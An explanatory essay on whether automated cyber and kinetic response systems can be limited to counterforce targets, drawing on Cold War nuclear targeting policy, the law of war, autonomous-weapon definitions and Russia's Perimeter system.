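# Targeting constraints for automated response systems in cyber and kinetic defence

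## What the two kinds of target are, and what an automated response is

In nuclear strategy, counterforce targeting means aiming at an opponent's military forces, above all its weapons and the systems that command them. Missile silos and airfields that house nuclear-armed bombers are counterforce targets. Countervalue targeting means aiming at what the opponent values but does not fight with, such as the people of a city or the car plants that employ them. Strategists developed both concepts during the Cold War, for wars in which political leaders and generals would choose the targets.

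The same choice now arises for automated systems that respond to an attack without waiting for a person. Navies have used guns that do this for decades, and software that reacts to network intruders works on a similar principle. The choice of target hardly comes up when such a system only stops incoming attacks. Once it can reach further, someone has to decide in advance what it may hit, and an obvious proposal is to restrict it to counterforce targets. Such a rule is a targeting constraint, which limits what a system may hit rather than when it may act or who must approve.

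The terms counterforce and countervalue describe a strike's target, not the damage it causes. Bomber bases often lie near large cities, and critics of counterforce planning have long objected that a strike on the bases alone would kill millions of civilians. A system that fully obeyed a counterforce limit could still cause deaths on that scale.

### What each kind of target is good for

The two kinds of target reflect two uses of force. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished force that seizes, disarms or obstructs from force that hurts. He argued that an armed state can inflict suffering on purpose, not only as the incidental effect of war that traditional military science took it to be. He considered this power to hurt one of the most impressive attributes of military force.

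Deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by shaping what the attacker expects from it, divides along similar lines. The Nuclear Policy 101 lecture notes (2025) give the usual definitions and refer readers to Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment means threatening unacceptable harm after an attack, while deterrence by denial means convincing the adversary that the attack will not succeed at an acceptable cost.

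Countervalue targets suit punishment, which works by threatening what the opponent cannot bear to lose. Counterforce targets suit denial, because a missile destroyed in its silo cannot be launched. These pairings are not strict, since a government may care more about its army and command bunkers than about its citizens, in which case a threat to its forces also punishes it. Countervalue targets do little for denial in a short war, because destroying a city does not stop missiles already in the air.

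Timing matters as much as the target. A first strike is the opening nuclear attack, and a second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive it. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter argued that his contemporaries had confused deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first. On his account, deterrence comes from being able to strike back despite an attack, and even a large arsenal may not deter if the enemy can destroy it on the ground.

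The order of firing affects the choice of target. Suppose two sides each have 100 missiles in silos, with five warheads per missile, and two warheads aimed at a silo have a 95 per cent chance of destroying the missile inside. The side that fires first needs 200 warheads, or 40 missiles, to cover every enemy silo. About five enemy missiles survive, and the attacker still has 60. The victim's 25 remaining warheads can cover 12 of those 60 missiles at two per silo, or 25 cities at one per city. A small surviving force can therefore punish the attacker much more effectively than it can disarm it. Missiles on submarines ease this constraint because they are hard to find and modern ones are accurate enough to hit military targets in a second strike. But an automated system built to answer a nuclear attack still starts out under pressure to target cities, whatever its designers would prefer.

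### What counts as an automated response

An automated response system, once activated, chooses and carries out a response to an attack without a further human decision. The nearest official category is the autonomous weapon, which the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The two categories only partly overlap. A drone sent out to look for tanks is an autonomous weapon but not an automated response system, because it isn't responding to an attack. The directive also expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't cover automated responses such as software that attacks an intruder's computer.

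Autonomous weapons do not need artificial intelligence. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, note that some classifications include even landmines. These weapons all use a target profile, which is a description, such as a speed, a radar signal or a shape, that the weapon compares with what its sensors detect. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish them from decision support systems, which give people information or recommendations and apply no force. A misidentified target can lead directly to a death when the error is in an autonomous weapon, whereas an error in a decision support system causes harm only if a person acts on it.

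States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. A UN group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) has been working on one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The provisionally agreed wording in the group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated for the record that the wording is based on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. On that reading, buying a gun for defence does not exclude it from the category. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to spend two years drafting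 an instrument, without deciding its legal force.

### Interception, strike-back and retaliation

People use "response" for three different acts, and much confusion about automated defence comes from treating them as one. Suppose a coastal launcher fires a missile at a warship, or an intruder breaks into a company's network.

| Act | At sea | On a network | What the system has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
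| Blocking or intercepting | Shoot down the missile | Cut the intruder's connection | That something hostile is arriving |
| Striking the source | Hit the launcher | Disable the computer the intrusion came from | Where the attack came from, and what else is there |
| Retaliating elsewhere | Hit a naval base, or a port | Disrupt some other network of the attacker's | Who is responsible, and what a blow there would do |

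Interception means destroying an incoming weapon before it arrives. Strike-back is a physical attack on the place or unit that an attack came from. A cyber counter-attack, often called hacking back, disrupts or damages computers outside the defender's network in response to an intrusion, whether or not the intrusion came from those computers. The further a response's target is from the incoming attack itself, the more the response depends on attribution, the work of establishing which machine, operator and state were behind the attack.

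A counterforce limit restricts interception, strike-back and retaliation to very different degrees. An interceptor that works properly hits a weapon, so it meets the limit almost by definition. Strike-back usually targets a weapon too, but the launcher may be in a residential street. Retaliation could be aimed at any target, so only the limit rules out striking a civilian port instead of a naval base. The three responses also deter in different ways. Interception deters by denial and retaliation by punishment, while strike-back does some of each because it removes a launcher that could fire again and makes the attacker suffer a loss for firing.

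American policy already treats interception as a special case. The Pentagon directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that engage equipment, as opposed to people, to intercept attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle, provided the systems defend a crewed ship or vehicle or an installation with people in it. A battery that automatically shelled the launcher behind an attack would not be intercepting, so on a plain reading it would need the senior review. The exemption for uncrewed craft is worded more loosely. It covers engaging equipment "for defending" them and does not include the word "intercept", which seems to leave room for some strike-back.

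### Approval, supervision, or neither

Such a machine can operate under three levels of human control. In the first, a human approves each action, so the machine may find and track a target but attacks only after someone chooses that target. In the second, the machine acts by itself while a human supervises and can stop it. In the third, nobody approves its actions or is in a position to intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the academic phrase "human in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, and "human on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. An automated response system, as defined above, can be supervised or unsupervised, but a system that waits for approval each time falls outside the definition.

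The value of supervision depends on how much time operators have to intervene. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the ship's radar detects it at 15 kilometres, the crew has 50 seconds to notice that the gun is firing at the wrong target, be sure of it, and stop the firing. Under the Pentagon's definition, operators must be able to terminate an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, which is difficult against a fast target.

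American policy does not require a human in the loop, Michael Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although many people believe it does. A Bloomberg report from June 2026, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a revised US targeting doctrine that foresees a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

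It is also not always clear what a person has approved. The Pentagon counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks; picking a model of tank is not enough. The chair of the UN group made nearly the same distinction in September. Just Security describes a case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation seen twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is doubtful that the original human choice still covers what they hit.

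All of this concerns who decides, which is separate from what the weapon may hit. For example, a person can approve an attack on a city, while an unsupervised gun may be physically unable to reach one.

### The legal vocabulary

Under the law of war, a military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction gives a definite military advantage. The rule of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military objectives and fighters, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

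"Military objective" is a broader category than "counterforce target". A railway bridge that carries ammunition trains can be a military objective even though it belongs to the civilian economy, and so can other dual-use objects, which serve both soldiers and civilians. A promise to hit only military targets is therefore ambiguous. It may refer only to the opponent's forces or to the much larger set of targets the law permits.

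Automation makes it harder to say when an operator must verify a target, as the lawyer Aurel Sari explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). An operator who picks one target and sends a weapon to it can verify that target before launch. If the operator supplies only a category and the machine finds the instance, nobody knows at launch what must be verified. On Sari's reading, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the operator must still complete verification before activation. Sari argues that this is impossible, because the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object the system selects. Proportionality raises the same difficulty, because nobody can weigh the civilian harm from attacking an object before knowing that it is a lawful target. The argument is persuasive for a weapon that searches a town, but it matters less on the open sea,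 where almost anything that fits an anti-ship missile's target profile is a lawful target.

### Four questions, asked of a ship's gun

Whether an automated response can be kept to military targets depends on four questions. A radar-guided gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, is a simple machine that illustrates each one.

The owner of an automated response system decides what it may hit, which is a choice of policy and law. For a ship's automated gun, the owner might allow only missiles on course for that ship, which excludes other vessels and the launcher on the coast. That rule fits in one sentence, but a system that retaliates could need a long target list and a legal staff.

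The gun recognises a target only by computing values such as speed and heading from radar returns and comparing them with a target profile. A harmless aircraft flying fast and low towards the ship could fit that profile, and the gun would then hit the wrong target while following its instructions exactly. Sari observes that such systems have mostly faced targets that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. A crude profile works well enough in those conditions. Machine learning is now extending automated targeting to more varied targets in more crowded surroundings, where a crude profile may not be adequate.

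Even with a good target profile, an automated system may not keep to its limits. The U.S. Department of Defense lists software errors, jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and human error among the causes of failure. It wants a system that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to break it off or ask its operator. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. Even when a gun correctly selects a missile as its target, some rounds miss and land elsewhere.

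**Can an opponent believe in the limit?** An enemy captain can estimate the gun's range and see that it threatens no port, so he has to take very little on trust. A long-range missile launcher with software that permits fire only at enemy launch sites looks the same from outside whether or not the restriction is switched on. Just Security describes a similar present-day case, the Altius, an attack drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but procedure and system design require its operators to approve each attack. An opponent cannot observe a procedure, and may well plan for what the hardware could do without it. An opponent who does believe in the limit could park its own launcher next to a hospital, so that return fire would endanger the hospital.

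## Why nuclear strategists separated forces from cities

The first integrated American nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), did not separate military forces from cities. It originally called for one massive strike on the Soviet Union and its allies, launched either before a Soviet attack or in response to one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SIOP 62 Brief* (1961) summarises an earlier military study that compared retaliation against mainly military targets, mainly urban and industrial targets, and a mixture of the two. But the president still had no plan for destroying missile bases while sparing cities.

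### Sparing cities in order to threaten them

In June 1962, US defence secretary Robert McNamara told graduating students at Ann Arbor, Michigan, that planners should approach nuclear war, as far as feasible, much as commanders had approached earlier wars, aiming to destroy the enemy's military forces rather than his civilian population (*The No-Cities Doctrine*, 1962). The United States and its allies would keep enough weapons in reserve, even after a surprise attack, to destroy the enemy's society "if driven to it". McNamara hoped that sparing Soviet cities at first, while holding that reserve, would give Soviet leaders a strong reason to spare American ones.

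For the same reason, McNamara opposed small national nuclear forces aimed at cities, such as the one France was building. He argued that using such a force against a major power's cities would be suicidal, and that using it against military targets would hardly affect the war. A small force might also be vulnerable on the ground, which would invite the enemy to destroy it first. McNamara wanted a single campaign under central control instead.

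Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966), long extracts of which appear in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), that an enemy city left standing serves as a hostage. If the United States could destroy the city just as well twelve or forty-eight hours later, and destroying it now would do little to weaken the enemy's forces, then an immediate attack would throw away the main means of influencing the enemy. Schelling found the idea in a speech by Archidamus, a king of Sparta some 2,400 years ago, who advised sparing the enemy's land as long as possible because people who still have something to lose are easier to deal with.

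Schelling also insisted that sparing cities and attacking forces are separate ideas. A government attacks missiles to destroy them before the enemy can fire them, and it spares cities so that it can still threaten to destroy them. It can do either without the other. The same is true for the owner of an automated response system, who can forbid it to hit cities without requiring it to seek out missiles.

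The hostage strategy and large strikes on military targets can work against each other. The strategy works best if enemy leaders can see what is happening, control their own forces and notice which targets the attacker has avoided. A large strike on military targets makes all of that harder, because it creates confusion and may hit the command posts the enemy would use to order a halt. Schelling saw no obvious answer to whether an attacker should destroy those posts. Doing so might disrupt the enemy's attack, but it might also leave nobody able to surrender. The strategy also requires someone on the other side who can decide to hold back, and under automatic retaliation there may be no such person.

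Peace campaigners said McNamara's proposal made war acceptable, and military hard-liners complained that it made war look soft to the Soviets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011), he soon played the idea down and embraced "assured destruction", a standard that measured deterrence by how much of the Soviet population and industry American forces could destroy. Planning for less than all-out war continued, however.

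### The limited options of 1974

In the war plan, the idea of sparing cities survived as a way of sorting targets by location. The declassified records in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) show three tasks from the Nixon years. ALPHA covered nuclear forces outside urban areas, together with the top military and political command centres. BRAVO covered conventional forces outside urban areas. CHARLIE covered nuclear forces inside urban areas and 70 per cent of urban industry. A bomber base inside a city was therefore in the same category as the factories around it, although only the base is strictly a counterforce target.

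The president could order ALPHA alone only as a pre-emptive strike, which in 1971 meant using about 3,200 weapons against 1,700 installations. For retaliation, he could choose ALPHA and BRAVO, with about 3,200 weapons, or all three tasks, with about 4,000. The smaller retaliation used four-fifths as many weapons as the larger one, so Soviet leaders under attack could hardly have recognised it as restraint. By 1973 the smallest option still used 2,500 warheads, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*.

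Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, pressed for smaller nuclear options. In *Nuclear Policy*, he told Nixon that every planned response to aggression required a major attack on the Soviet Union, even though the two countries were now roughly equal in nuclear strength. He worried that this threat was no longer credible. On 17 January 1974, Nixon issued National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which called for a wide range of limited options. These were meant to clearly limit the scale of an attack, leave some vital targets standing as hostages, and help end the war at the lowest feasible level of conflict.

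The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, had already described parts of the policy to journalists, and it became known as the "Schlesinger Doctrine". That March, Schlesinger (1974) wrote in *Strategic Forces* that Washington needed options "other than suicide or surrender". Suicide here meant a massive reply that would bring on general war, and surrender meant doing nothing after a limited attack.

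The Pentagon's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons*, which put the memorandum into practice, has an annex on prohibited target categories and optional withholds. A withhold lets the president exclude some targets from a planned attack. He might spare command posts in Moscow so that he could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. Prohibitions always apply, but an optional withhold takes effect only if someone invokes it, so a system that acts by itself would need every exclusion settled in advance.

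The policy kept large strikes in case a war escalated anyway, and these did not follow a counterforce pattern. Kissinger wanted them to make it harder for the Soviet Union to quickly regain major-power status, by attacking its military, economic and political structures. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *NSDM 242* likewise records a greater emphasis on targets critical to the enemy's recovery after the war.

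Officials also doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war small. In a 1969 discussion recorded in Burr's collection, R. Jack Smith of the CIA called a limited Soviet attack the least likely contingency. A Pentagon study from the same period found that American command centres could execute a preplanned attack but were not survivable or capable enough for a limited war. The framework lasted nonetheless, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a think tank that favours counterforce targeting, credits it with setting a direction that every later administration accepted.

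### How many missiles survive a disarming strike

Strategists call a strike disarming if it destroys so many of the opponent's nuclear weapons that the opponent can no longer retaliate effectively. Suppose the opponent has 100 missiles in separate silos, and each attacking warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its silo. One warhead per silo leaves 20 missiles on average, and a second warhead per silo reduces that average to 4. In general, if each of N silos receives k warheads with kill probability p, the expected number of surviving missiles is N × (1 − p)^k.

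| Chance that one warhead destroys its silo | Survivors, one warhead each | Survivors, two each | Survivors, three each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 100 silos, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, an average of four missiles will survive. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.96^100, which is less than 2 per cent.

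The formula also assumes that the shots are independent, so that one warhead's failure does not change the chance that the next will fail. Real failures may cluster. Suppose the figure of 0.8 is an average over 80 silos that the warhead always destroys and 20 that are too strong for it. A second warhead at each silo then destroys nothing more, and 20 missiles survive instead of 4. A guidance error common to all the attacker's missiles would have a similar effect, and tests against a practice target would not reveal it if it appeared only on the wartime route.

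The defender can save more missiles by spreading them out. Schelling's *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967) gives a formula for how many survive. If X missiles are spread evenly over Y sites, M warheads attack, and each site has a chance P of surviving one warhead, then X × P^(M/Y) missiles survive on average. With 100 missiles, 200 attacking warheads and P at 0.2, putting two missiles on each of 50 sites leaves an average of 0.16 missiles. Putting one missile in each of 100 silos and adding 100 empty silos that the attacker cannot tell from the full ones leaves an average of 20.

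Larger forces help as well. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Equal arsenals can therefore become safer as they grow, contrary to the usual hope of disarmament, though Schelling warned that the model was too simple to justify an arms race. The benefit also shrinks as missiles become more accurate. If each has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, the attacker facing 800 missiles needs roughly 1,200 rather than 2,400.

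### Why strikes on weapons tempt both sides to fire first

In a crisis, the owner of the 100 silos has 100 missiles to use if he fires first, but only about four if he waits and the other side fires two warheads at each silo. He may therefore fire on suspicion alone. His opponent can work this out, and so has a reason to fire even earlier. Schelling compared the situation to a gunfight in which each man shoots in self-defence because he expects the other to do the same.

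Missiles that can hit only cities cannot disarm the enemy. Schelling called a weapon that can hurt only people profoundly defensive, because it "provides its possessor no incentive to strike first". The central objection to counterforce is that aiming at enemy forces spares civilians but threatens the opponent's ability to retaliate. An automated system limited to enemy missiles could also make an opponent fear being disarmed, because its owner could use such accurate weapons to start a war as well as to answer an attack.

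How much the objection matters depends on what the enemy would do if his weapons were not attacked. Schelling considered the two extremes in *Arms and Influence*. If the enemy is certain to fire everything at once, the case for destroying his weapons quickly is conclusive. If he would prefer to pause and negotiate but would fire his missiles rather than lose them, attacking them would cause him to fire. A government at war would seldom know which enemy it faced.

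Defenders of counterforce have answered the objection. *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for "Tripolar" Deterrence* (Trachtenberg, 2024) introduces a National Institute for Public Policy symposium at which Keith Payne, the institute's president, argued that no rational government would start a war that was sure to destroy it merely because it feared a possible attack. He compared this to jumping off a cliff for fear of being pushed. The comparison works well when an attack is unlikely. In a severe crisis, however, an attack may seem almost certain, and a government might fire a few weapons to frighten its opponent into stopping, which is not the same as choosing its own destruction.

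Payne's colleague John Harvey, a former Pentagon official, did not go as far as Payne. Harvey had taken part in exercises in which a president had only tens of minutes to order a launch before enemy missiles reached American silos. He told the same audience that accurate missiles do introduce an element of instability, and said, "There is no way around it." But he thought that changes to American and Russian forces in recent decades had eased the problem. Submarines are the clearest example of how forces can ease it, because their missiles don't have to be launched before the silos are hit. Schelling had welcomed submarines for that reason, even Soviet ones.

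### Damage limitation and the return of accuracy

The other argument for counterforce is that if deterrence fails, destroying enemy warheads on the ground keeps them from hitting cities at home. Strategists call this damage limitation, and McNamara kept it as a goal after he adopted assured destruction. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* records his view that the United States must be able to destroy an attacker's capability to wage war "so as to limit damage to this country".

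The value of damage limitation depends heavily on the forces that the strike cannot reach. In the silo example, two warheads per silo cut the enemy's 100 missiles to 4. If he has another 200 missiles on submarines, 204 of his 300 survive, far more than he needs to destroy every large city in a country. An American assessment from the early 1970s, which Burr also reproduces, concluded that US forces could not destroy a significant part of Soviet nuclear delivery capability and so could not significantly limit damage. Harvey's argument is more plausible for strikes on a smaller nuclear power. He believes that a disarming strike could succeed against some countries, and that a president would want such options available even in a shooting war with Russia.

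Technology has strengthened that side of the argument. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, American political scientists, argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better guidance had made silos much more vulnerable, while better sensors were making mobile missiles and submarines easier to find. Greater accuracy moves the attacker down the rows of the table above, but it is useless against a missile he cannot locate. If his sensors find only half of 100 truck-mounted missiles, 50 survive however many accurate warheads he has.

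In a 2023 paper that Trachtenberg quotes, Lieber and Press urged Washington to reconsider its ban on deliberately targeting civilians, which applies even to retaliation after a major nuclear attack on the American homeland. They expected a policy of targeting only weapons (counterforce) to require a large arsenal and probably to start a three-way arms race with Russia and China. This is compatible with their earlier work. A strike on silos may now be feasible, but if each silo requires two warheads, the attacker needs 600 more warheads when an opponent builds 300 more silos, even if some of those silos are decoys.

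### What American policy permits

Official US guidance from 2013, by contrast, requires the country to keep significant counterforce capabilities and rules out relying on a "counter-value" or "minimum deterrence" strategy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy*. Minimum deterrence means keeping a small arsenal that could do little except punish. The Arms Control Association's *Little Content, Even Less Satisfaction in Obama's Nuclear Weapons Policy* criticizes this passage of the guidance for describing only what the strategy is not.

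The 2020 version still rejected countervalue targeting. Soofer and Costlow (2022) write in *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy* that neither the 2013 nor the 2020 report expresses confidence that anyone could control escalation once nuclear war began. In his 2024 guidance, President Biden directed planners to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time and kept the requirement that nuclear plans comply with the law of armed conflict.

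The US government first made that legal commitment unconditionally in 2013, according to *Two Myths about Counterforce* (2023) by James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In 1985 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately opposed ratifying a treaty on the law of war, partly because its rules against indiscriminate attack might limit the usefulness of nuclear weapons. In 1995 the government accepted only that "various principles" of that law would apply.

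The commitment still allows a proportionate attack on a headquarters in the middle of a city. Russia's National Defense Control Center is in downtown Moscow, and the headquarters of China's missile force is in Beijing, a city of 22 million people. The strategic categories therefore divide targets differently from the legal ones.

| Target | Usual strategic label | Position under the law of war |
|---|---|---|
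| Missile silo in a desert | Counterforce | Military objective; fallout on distant cities still counts as civilian harm |
| Missile-force headquarters in a capital | Counterforce | Military objective; civilian harm may make the attack unlawful |
| Refinery that fuels an army | Disputed | Can be a military objective |
| Residential district | Countervalue | Not a lawful target |

The refinery's status is disputed because strategists disagree about which targets count as counterforce. Harvey includes conventional forces, the industry that supports them and national political control, and reserves "countervalue" for assets that do not directly support war. He treats the deliberate targeting of people as only one part of countervalue targeting, so some countervalue targets could be lawful on his definition. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* gives a narrower list of typical counterforce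 targets: nuclear delivery systems, command centres and stores of weapons of mass destruction. An engineer told to restrict a machine to "counterforce targets" would build very different target lists from these two descriptions.

### The dispute of 2023

China's growing arsenal led to a public dispute over these definitions. In September 2023, Payne, Harvey and two other former officials published a paper arguing against deliberately targeting populations. They quoted General Bernard Rogers, a NATO commander who said in 1986 that he would not fire a nuclear weapon into a city. Acton replied that Rogers was talking about short-range weapons for stopping an advancing army, and so almost certainly about West German cities. The presidential directive in force in 1986 listed the Soviet industrial base and national leadership as targets. The president could hold back strikes on them at first, but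 in an all-out war the air force would have fired many weapons into many cities.

The present target list still appears to have much of that breadth. The most recent war plan that the government has even partly declassified dates from 2009. Its four target categories were military forces, weapons-of-mass-destruction infrastructure, military and national leadership, and war-supporting infrastructure. Acton does not see how planners could cover the last two categories without striking cities.

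Acton proposed removing nuclear forces, their command systems and national leaders from the target list, while keeping conventional forces and war-supporting industry on it. His main reason is stability. He argues that Russian and Chinese nuclear forces are likely to survive any attack in large numbers, so targeting them saves few American lives and gives Russia and China a motive to fire early. The remaining targets would still allow small strikes, such as one low-yield weapon on an isolated base, and large ones that would end Russia or China as a functioning state. Acton opposes targeting populations and considers his list no less lawful than the current one. He accepts that an all-out war fought under it might kill more civilians, but expects the lower risk of such a war to outweigh that.

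Payne replied that the United States cannot choose its targets for convenience, because in deterrence "the enemy gets the only vote". Studies going back to the 1960s had concluded that Moscow values its military power, its political control and its ability to recover from a war, so a deterrent has to threaten those. He also denied that American restraint would prevent an arms race, quoting former defence secretary Harold Brown on the Soviets, "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build". He pointed out that conventional forces had long been part of counterforce planning, which is true, and Acton had said so himself. Trachtenberg grouped Acton's article with the case for targeting civilians, which is a poor description of a proposal to target armies and factories. Payne's point about what Moscow values is harder to dismiss, although Acton had already argued that leaders who survived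 the ruin of their state would have lost their power anyway.

The two sides also disagreed about how many people counterforce would kill. Harvey expected 200 warheads aimed at cities to cause 50 to 70 million casualties, and a lawful strike on silos, submarine bases and bomber airfields to cause 10 to 12 million. The lower figure assumes that many warheads burst too high for the fireball to touch the ground, which avoids most of the fallout. Acton cites a study estimating that strikes on China's three new silo fields would kill millions of people if the population shelters and tens of millions if it does not. Most of the dead would be in Beijing, which is 700 kilometres from the nearest field but usually downwind.

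Acton's stronger criticism is that studies with low casualty figures leave out the urban headquarters and industries that Payne and his co-authors insist the United States must be able to hit. Payne objects that high estimates ignore the legal duty to limit civilian harm. Both criticisms are fair, and they imply that a casualty figure for "counterforce" means little until someone specifies the targets and the height of the explosions. Harvey's comparison shows that a strike confined to nuclear forces could kill far fewer people than one designed to kill as many as possible, but it is much less useful for estimating deaths in a war in which planners targeted all four categories in the 2009 plan.

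Acton's proposal would reassure an opponent only if he believed that his silos were no longer targets. That is hard to verify, because a warhead assigned to a tank factory looks the same as one assigned to a silo. Harvey remarked of an earlier American assurance that an adversary worries about capabilities rather than words. Acton also argues against building extra warheads to target China's new silos, and that restraint would be easier to observe.

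## Automatic nuclear retaliation and what is left to hit

Under all of these war plans, a president still had to order the attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an American strike killed everyone who could give such an order. Western writers usually call it the Dead Hand.

Official information about the system is scarce. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the Russian defence ministry dates it to 1986, and that the commander of the missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. Most other information comes from former Soviet officers and a small number of documents.

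### From the alarm to the launch order

Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. If radars or satellites reported an attack, the General Staff would set up a conference call among political and military leaders, who could then send a "preliminary command". This command made a launch possible but did not launch anything, so the leaders could send it even if they doubted the alarm.

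The same command authorised a reserve command post to order a launch itself if two main conditions were met. Nuclear weapons must have exploded on Soviet territory, and the post must have lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, describe a network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors for detecting the explosions. In their account, the system then waited between 15 minutes and an hour. If no order to halt arrived, launch authority passed to duty officers in an underground bunker. The officers would fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles.

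Accounts differ on whether those officers had any choice. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in a 1992 interview (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*) that the system would launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button, although it stayed switched off except in a crisis. Podvig cites Soviet documents that discuss a fully automatic mode but show that it had too little support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way. The documents are better evidence than one officer's memory. If they are right, Perimeter is not quite an automated response system, because someone still has to decide to fire, though that person no longer has to be a national leader.

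### Waiting for the explosions

Launch on warning means firing because sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. Soviet planners distinguished it from firing at two later points.

| Kind of launch | When the order goes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | After sensors report an attack, before the first explosion | The report may be false |
| Launch under attack | After the first explosions, while other warheads are still in flight | Commanders have minutes, and may already be dead |
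| Retaliation after riding out the attack | After the attack is over | Only a small part of the force may survive |

Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), a specialist website, published notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked for the Soviet commission that oversaw the arms industry. Khromov wrote that the order to launch under attack could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Korobushin remembered the main aim as a control system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches. Satellites gave about 30 minutes' notice, radar confirmed the attack about 14 minutes before impact, and an order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. Khromov may have been describing the rule for when to launch, and Korobushin what the system was able to do.

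Russia's present practice is less certain. Since 2020, Russia has reserved the right in its published doctrine to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be partly intended to keep an attacker uncertain. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) urged the Russian and American presidents to jointly give up launch on warning.

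### What Perimeter would hit

No public source lists Perimeter's targets. Korobushin said that Soviet forces never planned or practised selective strikes and would have answered any American nuclear attack with full force. Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that Russian missiles, which no longer keep their wartime targets loaded in peacetime, revert to those targets if launched without a flight plan. If the command rockets send only a launch code, the surviving missiles would strike the targets the last war plan assigned them.

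The expected size of the strike suggests that its targets were cities and industry. Korobushin recalled that planners considered the destruction of 40 to 45 per cent of American economic output to be unacceptable damage. A Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Eighty warheads could have destroyed only a small fraction of the roughly one thousand American missile silos of the 1980s, but they could have wrecked the country's largest cities. However, planners used the figure for economic output to decide how large a force to build, not where to aim each missile, and some of the 80 targets may have been military.

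### The empty silos

Retaliation follows an attack, so some of the weapons it might destroy have already been launched. Suppose an opponent with 200 single-missile silos has fired 150 missiles. As in the earlier examples, each attacking warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its silo, so a loaded silo targeted by two warheads has a 4 per cent chance of surviving. A responder that cannot tell which silos are empty has to target all 200. It needs 400 warheads to reduce the remaining 50 missiles to about 2, and 300 of those warheads fall on empty silos.

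| What the responder knows | Silos to cover | Warheads needed | Warheads that hit empty silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which 50 silos are still loaded | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 of the 150 empty silos | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Nothing | 200 | 400 | 300 |

If the responder had fired first, when every silo was full, the same 400 warheads would have destroyed 192 missiles. A first strike therefore uses about two warheads for each missile destroyed, while a blind reply uses more than eight.

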